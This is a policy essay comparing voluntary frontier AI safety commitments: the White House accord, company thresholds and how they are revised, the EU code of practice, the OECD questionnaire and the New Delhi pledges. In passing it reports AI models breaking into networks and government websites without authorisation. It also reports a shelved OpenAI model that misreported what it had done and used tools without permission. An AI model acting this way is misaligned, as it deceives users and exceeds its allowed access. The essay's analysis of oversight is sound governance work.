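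A company or its auditor can get around this by planting fake intrusions and counting how many the controls catch. If the controls catch 80 out of 100, an outsider can divide the eight reported cases by 0.8 and estimate that about ten took place. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the fakes resemble real intrusions, and a capable model's real intrusions may be harder to spot. Even so, the catch rate would be a useful indicator, and a company could publish it without revealing much about how its controls work.

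Small counts, such as the four Anthropic cases that Mascellino mentions, are also unreliable. If a company's models caused an average of four independent intrusions a year, the company would have two or fewer in about one year in four, even if nothing about the models changed. A drop from four cases to two would therefore be weak evidence that new controls had worked. To show a real improvement, a company might need several years of data, or data on a much larger number of minor incidents.

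The accord's internal controls cover biosecurity and chemical threats, where the feared disasters have not happened. Another year without a disaster is very weak evidence that a company's controls are good, since a company with poor controls would most likely have had a quiet year too. For these risks, outsiders will have to rely mainly on inputs and outputs, such as how the company tested a model and what the tests found. Intrusions have already happened several times, so a promise about them could include an outcome, as long as the company also reported how much its models were used and how well it could detect a problem.

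The companies would first need a shared definition of an intrusion. Otherwise, one company might report every attempt by a model to reach a blocked website, while another reports only successful break-ins. Their totals would not be comparable, and the company with the lower total might be the less careful one. The signatories have already agreed to write standards together, and this definition would be a sensible place to start.

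### The cases for and against a short text

Several people involved in the accord defended it as a beginning. Duball reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called it "a start" and, according to Rugaber and colleagues, said the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Amodei has been prominent in calling for slower AI development, and people who disagree about something so basic might have taken much longer to reach an agreement that settled every detail first. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the framework "in many ways a positive step" despite the open questions.

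Outsiders can also build on a short public text. Barbry doubts that self-regulation will solve the problem, but thinks that companies "cannot simply" ignore such codes when calls for regulation are growing. Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models. The United States did not join them, but the call is one sign of the pressure on companies at the time.

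The December deadlines are the best evidence for this view. The companies returned within ten weeks and accepted dates, although in October it was reasonable to predict that the accord would have no sequel, particularly since Trump's adviser David Sacks was already treating it as mission accomplished, in Basu's words. It's less clear how much the accord contributed, because the visa incident and the new task force would have put pressure on the companies anyway. The steps they accepted are also among the easiest available. Hiring an auditor is a small burden for a company of this size compared with publishing a critical audit report or delaying a model. Agreement on a date for the first published audit would be much stronger evidence that the accord can grow.

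The December deadlines do little to answer the critics' main objection, Wheeler's point that the companies decide what their own oversight covers. Each company writes its own roadmap and minimum standards, and each can decide which of its models are at the frontier. Suppose one company counts only its newest model and another counts every model it runs. If an older model at the first company breaks into a customer's network, the break-in falls outside the audit and the company can still get a clean report. The second company would have to report the same event as a failure, and might look worse for it.

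xAI's founder, Elon Musk, said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". That would actually be stricter than what they signed, since none of the four layers has one company inspect another. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the whole approach. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, Pascal argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. If that is right, better wording would not rescue a voluntary accord.

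The roadmaps could weaken Wheeler's objection even if the companies still choose their own scope. Once six roadmaps are public, readers can compare them to see whether one company leaves out biosecurity, or plans to check its older models two years later than its rivals do. Readers can also later compare each company's conduct with its own plan. These comparisons won't be possible if the roadmaps say only that the company will "strengthen monitoring", and the December commitment doesn't prevent such vague wording.

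Brevity does not explain what the accord leaves open, because a short text can also be specific. An invented clause for the external audit shows this:

> By 30 April 2027, and every six months after that, each company's external auditor will report on whether the controls on every model the company trains or runs met the company's published standards. The company will publish the report within 30 days and mark anything it removes.

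The clause is 47 words long and covers all six questions. Four clauses of that length would fit into half of the accord's 400 words. The clause would also be much more demanding to sign. "Every model" includes small ones that pose little danger, so a company would probably ask for an exemption, and the drafters would then have to define which models are small. A company could still write weak standards and pass its own test, but it would have to publish those standards first, so critics could argue about their content.

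## Letting each company set and revise its own thresholds

Under the White House accord, each company writes its own minimum standards. Sixteen companies had accepted a similar arrangement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives them all a general duty to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company writes its own thresholds and responses in a frontier safety framework, which it promised to publish before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

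The shared text puts some limits on what a company can write. The company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". If it cannot keep a risk below the threshold, it has promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all. The text also says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but not who should be able to make that assessment.

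*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, compares twelve frameworks, ten of them from the sixteen companies that first signed in Seoul. All twelve include a policy on updating the framework, so the thresholds will probably change.

### From a shared duty to a release decision

It takes six steps to get from the general duty to a decision about a particular model:

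1. The signatories agree that each of them will define intolerable risk.
2. A company chooses a danger and writes a threshold for it, such as a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon.
3. The company decides which safeguards a model past that threshold needs.
4. It tests each new model and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
5. If the model has crossed it, the company puts the safeguards in place and judges whether they work well enough.
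6. It releases the model, delays it or gives it up.

The signatories settled only the general duty together. Each company decides everything after that, including whether its own model has crossed its own threshold.

Anthropic's biological safeguards are an example of the later steps. In May 2025, the company activated its required safeguards, called "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3), for some models. They included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to develop them, because staff had to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model.

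### The if-then form

Such commitments have an if-then form: if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place. Companies can agree to them before the danger exists, and the safeguard requires little of them until a model gets close to the threshold. A company that expects X next year can make the same promise as one that thinks X is decades away.

Drafters could choose a threshold that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such thresholds relatively straightforward to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk. Better training methods can produce a dangerous ability with less computation. A threshold based on what the model can do tracks risk more closely but is harder to test.

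Anthropic found it much harder than it had expected to judge how much biological risk its models posed. The models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

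A promise can include a rule for cases where it is unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under this rule, doubt is a reason to apply the safeguard. OpenAI acted similarly in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its highest cyber threshold. OpenAI tightened its safeguards that month and concluded only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had met the threshold. If it had waited for proof, it would have tightened them more than three weeks later.

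The "then" half of a commitment can also be incomplete. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, the company must do the same during development. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It added that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

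Sixteen months later OpenAI needed that response, and only then developed part of it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring. If the monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI could hardly have written that requirement in 2025, before it had built the system, but without it outsiders could not have known then what would happen at the Critical threshold.

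### One biological threshold in three frameworks

The table compares thresholds for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's is its High threshold. Google's uses the wording from September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the most serious threats.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it can... | Terms a test could settle | Terms that need judgement |
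|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | A basic background, with an undergraduate science degree as the example | "Significantly"; "serious potential"; "catastrophic" |
| OpenAI | Give people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | The background; known threats; the tools of 2021 | Meaningful help |
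| Google | Help actors with low to medium resources in reference scenarios, so that expected harm rises on a severe scale | The scenarios, if Google fixes them in advance | Low to medium resources; expected harm; severe scale |

A company can recruit science graduates, give half of them the model and compare how well the two groups do on a laboratory task, but it still has to decide whether the difference is "significant". It also can't test the whole threshold, because nobody should make a biological weapon as a test. Testers use harmless substitutes instead, and experts can disagree about how much a good result on a substitute shows.

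OpenAI's threshold compares new models with what was available in a fixed year, so it can capture the combined effect of successive models. If a company instead compared each new model with whatever was already available, each might add only a little to the one before, and none would cross the threshold even if together they had made weapons far easier to build. Anthropic also uses a fixed year in its separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, where it suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. It gives several other reference points there, including harm comparable to COVID-19 and a team with millions of dollars. Applying these reference points still takes judgement, but they give critics something definite to argue about.

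### Who may change a framework

The Seoul signatories expected to revise their approaches as the science developed. They promised to be open about changes and give their reasons "through public updates". The text does not require advance notice or outside approval, and it does not prevent a company from weakening a threshold.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

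Anthropic lists every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to May 2026 on a public page. Several of the smaller updates come with a redline, a copy with every change marked. The two biggest revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0, have no redline on the page, although Anthropic explained both in writing. A table showing what became of each old promise would help, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read.

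The same page records that Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models every three months and in 2024 finished one round three days late. The company reported this itself, along with some other shortfalls, and extended the interval to six months on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. That reason is plausible, and the old interval was precise enough for the company to find that it was three days late. But the company also doubled the interval in response to missing it, and outsiders had no say in the change.

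Google DeepMind also lists all four versions of its framework with dates. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the April 2026 version was the only one published without a press release. The company added a note about it to its post on the previous version, but readers would have had to revisit that post to see the note. The analysis considers the update an improvement overall, though it finds the new governance section thin and the framework still reliant on internal judgement.

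Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The company said it intended to involve outside organisations, which could let them object before the text is final.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added a clause about competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

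A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a rival already offers a dangerous ability to everyone, a strict safeguard at OpenAI may inconvenience its customers and prevent very little harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The obvious danger is a race to the bottom, in which one careless company gives every other company a reason to relax its own safeguards.

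OpenAI's conditions only partly answer this objection. Outsiders can check whether the company has acknowledged an adjustment, but OpenAI judges whether the landscape has changed and whether the overall risk has increased. The promise to stay "more protective" apparently means more protective than the rival, which requires little if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. Its assessment of the overall risk should rule that out, but outsiders would have to trust that assessment.

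Any company can rewrite a voluntary promise when a rival undercuts it, but with this clause OpenAI has at least said in advance what it would do before rewriting its own. The clause would be stronger if OpenAI also promised that, before lowering a safeguard, it would name that safeguard and the rival's system.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, confirms that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

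Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It calls the goals public targets, "not hard commitments", and will grade its own progress.

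Anthropic gives three reasons: ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action, governments had moved slowly, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a RAND report that calls the security needed to protect model weights from the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may be less safe. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

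The main objection is that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before that point. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks before the rewrite, it had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic was therefore getting closer to the point where keeping the old promise would hurt it, though this doesn't show that the threshold caused the rewrite.

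Anthropic can fairly reply that it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. It had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. Withdrawing a commitment openly is better than quietly redefining it, because readers can see what was removed.

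The commitments that replaced the old promise are easier to check and less demanding. Anyone can see whether a report has appeared within six months. Anthropic still commits to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. But it decides for itself whether it is in the lead, and it can stop delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant.

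The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. It depends on the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic revised in April and again in July 2026. Under the July text, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture runaway self-improvement, which would not yet have begun in that case. The argument is sensible, but the definition also determines when the promise to delay and the duty to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report apply, so even a technical clarification can postpone both.

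The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which still include the promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic could answer that under the commitments, signatories' approaches "may evolve", and it has explained its reasons in public, as the commitments require. If that answer is good enough, a company can satisfy the Seoul text while giving up its most important promise.

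### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before the White House signing, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

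Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The delay was probably costly, because customers pay for models that can complete long tasks without help, and this one was better at that than its predecessors. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Outsiders could verify that OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and that a named executive had given specific reasons. They could not tell from the announcement how often the model had deceived users, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether it had set that rate before the tests. They also could not tell how much the timing influenced the decision. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and its president was about to visit the White House, which gave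 the company other reasons to hold back the model.

None of the reported reasons refers to the High or Critical thresholds in OpenAI's framework. Staff apparently applied a broader standard of honesty and obedience, and found a problem that a list of dangerous abilities could have missed. This is good evidence that a company can keep to an internal standard when a launch is only weeks away. It is weaker evidence for published thresholds, because OpenAI could have released the same model without visibly breaking a promise.

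OpenAI could make such decisions easier to check by publishing the standard before the tests and the results afterwards, even for a model it never releases. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. These organisations may be able to see information that the public could not in September.

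### Revision rules that keep a promise in force

A company needs to correct a bad test quickly, but it has much less need to weaken a safeguard quickly. If it suddenly wants to weaken one, the safeguard may have started to restrict what the company does. A good procedure therefore treats these changes differently. The 90 days in the table are only an example.

| Change | When it takes effect | What the company publishes |
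|---|---|---|
| A new test for the same threshold | At once | The test and the reason for it |
| A stricter threshold or safeguard | At once | The new text with changes marked |
| A weaker threshold or safeguard | After 90 days, and only for models whose training starts after that | The marked text, the reasons, and a list of current models that would face fewer duties |

Applying revised terms only to later models matters more than the waiting period. If there were only a waiting period, a company that found its nearly finished model over the threshold could wait 90 days and release it under weaker terms. It could not do so if the old terms still applied to that model. The drawback is that the company would have to keep a mistaken safeguard for one generation of models. The commitment could allow an exception for serious mistakes, provided that someone other than the company's executives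 approves it and the company publishes it before the release.

When companies and critics disagree about whether a change weakens a commitment, they can settle many of these disputes by applying the old and new texts to the same model. If the new text would impose fewer duties for that model, the change counts as weakening, even if the company calls it a clarification. Under this test, Anthropic's decision in July to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, would have had to wait, while its decision in April to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews would have taken effect at once.

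An outside body could also have the power to veto weaker terms. Anthropic currently only consults the trust about changes to the policy, but since April the trust has had to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. A veto over weaker safeguards would be a similar but larger power. It would be most useful if the trust's members had no financial interest in the company's next release.

These rules would have kept models already in training in February 2026 under the old policy and given outsiders three months to argue about the new one, but they would not have forced Anthropic to keep a promise it thought impossible. Anthropic said it had not yet reached the higher levels, so the delay would probably have done it little harm. The same delay would harm OpenAI more if a careless rival were taking its customers, and OpenAI might refuse to agree to it. A shorter delay might persuade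 it, as long as the old terms still covered models it had already trained.

A company could get around the delay by repealing it first, so the same waiting period has to apply to the revision rules themselves.

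## Codes and questionnaires that attach measures to broad aims

A company that writes its own thresholds also chooses its own tests and evidence. A shared text can settle some of these choices for everyone who signs it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets detailed measures under each broad commitment, and the G7's Hiroshima code relies on a questionnaire. The companies that joined the New Delhi commitments in February 2026 kept most of the choices about how to implement those commitments.

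### One EU commitment, from aim to evidence

The EU code has three chapters. Any developer of general-purpose models can use the chapters on transparency and copyright. The safety and security chapter is only for the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Each commitment states a general aim, followed by numbered measures that describe what a company will do. Appendices add detail to some measures.

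The commitment to analyse systemic risks shows how these layers fit together. For a new model that might help people carry out cyberattacks, they work as follows:

1. **Commitment.** The developer analyses each systemic risk it has identified. Every signatory has to consider large-scale cyberattacks, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation.
2. **Measure.** The developer tests the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour.
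3. **Appendix.** The testers try to get as much out of the model as real attackers could. Their teams need relevant expertise, for example three years' work in the field, and enough time, for which 20 business days is usually appropriate. Independent outsiders also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.
4. **Evidence.** The developer writes a report with all the relevant results, an account of how it ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test.
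5. **Reader.** The European Commission's AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market, with nothing removed except what national security laws require. The office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, if it sends an interim version.

The random samples are a useful check that takes little effort. A model might score low on a hacking test because it can't hack, because it refused to try, or because the test software broke. An official who reads five samples has a fair chance of noticing a common fault, and the developer can't pick the five that look best. If the samples leave the office in doubt, it can ask for more.

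Most of this evidence goes to the regulator. Developers publish only a summary of the report, without sensitive commercial information, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A commitment can therefore be quite measurable for the AI Office even though journalists and customers have little evidence to judge it by.

The measures also contain many general terms. Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice". They define "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. The requirement can therefore become stricter as methods improve, without anyone rewriting it. Like any principle, it must be interpreted, and the code's signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently.

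### Voluntary signatures and mandatory duties

The AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that shows compliance by following the code has less paperwork and more legal certainty than it would with other methods. But following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

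A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, must show in another way that it meets the same duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that such companies might face closer scrutiny from regulators. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

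The duties have applied since August 2025. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The office can then impose fines.

This legal backing helps explain why companies would accept 40 pages of commitments, definitions and appendices. The detail saves them the work of figuring out for themselves what the Act's general duties mean. A purely voluntary accord offers no such saving, so its drafters can't assume that companies would accept as much detail.

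### Numerical targets in the early drafts

The code's drafters, independent experts appointed by the Commission, originally intended to give companies numerical targets. Their first draft, of November 2024, had little detail because they were still considering which key performance indicators to include. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published that December, contained dozens of provisional indicators, most with targets. The drafters wanted developers to have "a clear understanding of how to meet" each measure, and expected the final version to contain more detailed indicators.

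By March 2025 the drafters had changed their minds about performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none, and the drafters wrote in its opening pages that readers should not expect any in the final code. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The final text, published in July, omits the indicators but keeps parts of several of them.

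| Indicator and target in the second draft | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| The report compares risk with and without safeguards for 100% of identified risks | The same comparison, as a direct requirement |
| 80% of tests for the highest level of risk are state of the art | All tests in a full assessment are at least state of the art; no percentage |
| Hours spent drawing out a model's abilities for tests at the highest level of risk reach 75% of the hours spent on the largest non-safety project | Testers match the skill of likely attackers; no hours |
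| The company repeats 100% of tests for the highest level of risk every six months | An updated report every six months on the company's most capable models, with exceptions |
| 10% of research hours go to exploratory safety research | Tests include open-ended ones; no share of hours |
| The company shares guidance on good testing with 10 other parties | An introductory clause recognises the benefits of sharing; no number |

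The comparison with and without safeguards was not weakened, because a target of 100% is already a requirement. The demand for state-of-the-art tests became stricter on paper, while the target for sharing guidance almost disappeared. According to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, some of the copyright indicators also moved into the text of the measures.

The final code still contains many numbers. A developer that learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to report it, or two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has to assess its own safety framework at least every 12 months and keep technical records for ten years. The code also quantifies the attackers a developer has to guard against, as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Most of the remaining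 numbers determine when a company reports or how much evidence it provides, while most of those dropped set how much safety work it should do or how much of that work should meet a given standard.

### Were the drafters right to drop the targets?

Companies had objected to the targets. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods of assessing risk and discourage companies from automating the work. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model developers called the six-monthly repeat tests "overly burdensome" and asked to repeat tests only after a material change.

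The objection to counting hours is a good one, because a company that builds software to do a month of testing overnight would score worse than one that keeps testing by hand. Companies could also manipulate the figure. Suppose a company spends 20,000 hours on drawing out a model's abilities and 40,000 on its largest other project. Its score is 50%, below the 75% target. If it splits the other project into two equal halves, its score rises to 100% without any more hours of safety work.

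The target for state-of-the-art tests had a similar flaw. A company with four such tests and one older test would have met the 80% target. A company with seven such tests and three older ones would have missed it, at 70%, despite running more state-of-the-art tests. It could have met the target by dropping two older tests, even if they were still worth running.

The case against repeating tests every six months is weaker. A company with eight models and 20 tests of the most serious risks for each would have had to run 320 tests a year, which is a real burden. But if a company repeats tests only after a material change, it has to notice the change and admit that it is material. The final code is a reasonable compromise. Under it, a developer updates its report on each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within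 a month, or is no riskier than a model already judged safe.

Other groups wanted more measurement. CEPIC, a picture-rights group, complained in *From Bad to Worse* that without the indicators it was "nearly impossible to measure" whether developers were keeping their commitments, although it had considered the old indicators weak. ACM Europe TPC, a committee of computing professionals, asked in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2025) for metrics of scientific rigour that people could examine regularly. Its examples included whether others can verify the findings and whether testers declare competing interests, which would be harder to manipulate than a count of hours.

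Lobbying may have influenced the result. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in it and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). The companies certainly got changes they had asked for. But the drafters could have reached the same decision without any lobbying, because they had worried about badly chosen measures from the start. They wrote in the second draft that a fixed list of safeguards might become outdated or even counterproductive.

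CEPIC's complaint goes too far, since the AI Office can still check most of the reporting duties. But the drafters could have dropped the targets and kept some of the counts. If developers stated in every report how many tests they had run, how many outsiders had reproduced, and how many had used a model without safeguards, the office could compare developers without setting a passing number. Companies would have less reason to manipulate a count with no target, although they might still want to look good beside their rivals.

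### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima code originally had no reporting system. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, launched a questionnaire about how organisations carry out the code's eleven actions. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the questionnaire covers risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, ways to authenticate content, safety research and advancing human and global interests.

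The questionnaire in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mixes open questions with yes-or-no ones. An organisation describes in its own words how it tests whether a model is ready to move beyond development. It answers yes or no to whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. The OECD publishes every response in full under the organisation's name. Participation is voluntary, and an organisation can't present its answers as proof that it complies with another framework.

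The OECD published the first 19 organisations' reports together, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The initial round eventually produced 25 reports. The organisations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies, consultancies and research institutions.

The OECD analysed the responses that September. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) gives the analysis's main finding, that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The analysis is a useful survey of what organisations say they do, but it is weak evidence that their practices have improved, because there was no earlier round to compare with. Participation was also voluntary,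 and organisations with little to report had a reason not to take part.

### How far the answers can be compared

CADE presents the questionnaire as a way to compare organisations' approaches. Readers can see which organisations answered and which topics they covered, but it is much harder to tell from free text which of them does more. The table shows how two invented companies might answer three versions of a question about outside testing. Company A released four models last year and had outsiders test all of them. Company B released twelve and had outsiders test one.

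| Form of question | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| How do you use outside testers? | "We work with leading independent experts to test our models." | "Independent experts play a vital part in our approach to testing." |
| Do you use outside testers? | Yes | Yes |
| How many models did you release, and how many did outsiders test before release? | 4 released, 4 tested | 12 released, 1 tested |

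Both companies answer the free-text question truthfully, but a reader would learn almost nothing about how they differ. The yes-or-no answers are easy to compare but just as uninformative. The numerical answers show the difference, and each company could probably provide them in an afternoon. However, the companies would need a shared definition of a model. Otherwise, Company B could count its twelve releases as versions of one model and report a perfect record.

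Free text is still useful because someone who designs a form has to know in advance what to count, and a company may have invented a safeguard that nobody thought to ask about. An unusual answer can also show the OECD what the next version of the form should cover, even if it is hard to compare with other answers.

In 2026 the OECD revised the questionnaire after a pilot. The new version is open to organisations that only deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and the OECD hopes its simpler form will attract smaller firms. IT-Online reports that organisations can respond at any time and that the OECD invites them to update their answers every year. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for inclusion in the next analysis.

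Annual updates could be the most valuable part of the new system. Even if two companies' descriptions of their testing cannot be compared, a reader can compare one company's answers from 2026 and 2027 and ask about a practice that has disappeared. However, the 2025 answers no longer provide a baseline for questions the OECD changed in the revision. A simple tally of answers also becomes less informative as more kinds of organisation take part, because a bank that uses a chatbot has no reason to test for the same dangers as the company that built it.

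### The New Delhi commitments

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments deal mainly with who uses AI and how well it works for them, which reflects the focus of the summit where the companies made them. Singh and colleagues trace how the summits moved from the extreme risks of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in 2023, towards adoption and development. The thirteen participants included Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen alongside global companies.

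The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* describes a promise to develop richer measures of how AI is spreading through the world economy and to publish "anonymized, aggregated insights on adoption by the next AI Summit". An outsider can check whether each company has published something by then, although the deadline will move if the summit does. "Insights" is a much looser word than "data", so a company could meet the promise with either a table for every country and occupation or a single page of highlights.

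Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reports that the participants also kept their freedom to choose tools and methods. This could make their figures almost impossible to combine. Suppose an AI model has 100 users. Ten are programmers who each send 50 messages about code, and the other 90 each send five messages about other things. One company could report that 10% of its users write code with AI, while another with the same usage could report that 53% of its messages are about code. A government studying how AI affects jobs might draw opposite conclusions from the two reports.

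The companies' other promise was to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and different cultural settings. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026), Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues call it a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" and credit years of research and advocacy for it. The promise is clear about the activity, but "strengthen" describes a change, so outsiders also need to know how much of this testing a company did before February 2026. A company that tested in 20 languages in 2025 and 22 in 2026 has strengthened its testing, even if the two additions are Danish and Dutch.

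Judging whether companies have kept the commitment also requires knowing what they did before it. Anthropic had been publishing analyses of how people use Claude for a year before the summit, in its Economic Index, and OpenAI had published a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. If either company publishes another such study, it may have kept its promise without doing anything new. The commitment would matter more if it led to reports from companies that had never published such data, or to figures that several companies calculated the same way.

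Two small shared additions would help a lot. The companies could agree to publish one common figure, such as the share of active users in each country who use AI for work, alongside whatever else they like. For the language commitment, each could list the languages it tested, the number of test questions in each and the model's scores. Companies could still choose their own tools, and readers could compare the language lists next year to see whether testing had grown.

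### Comply or explain

Some companies will have good reasons not to use a common figure, so a code can let them depart from a measure if they say why. This approach, called "comply or explain", became well known through the Cadbury committee, which applied it to British company boards in 1992. For example, the UK's corporate governance code advises against having the same person as chair and chief executive, but a listed company can combine the roles if it gives shareholders its reasons.

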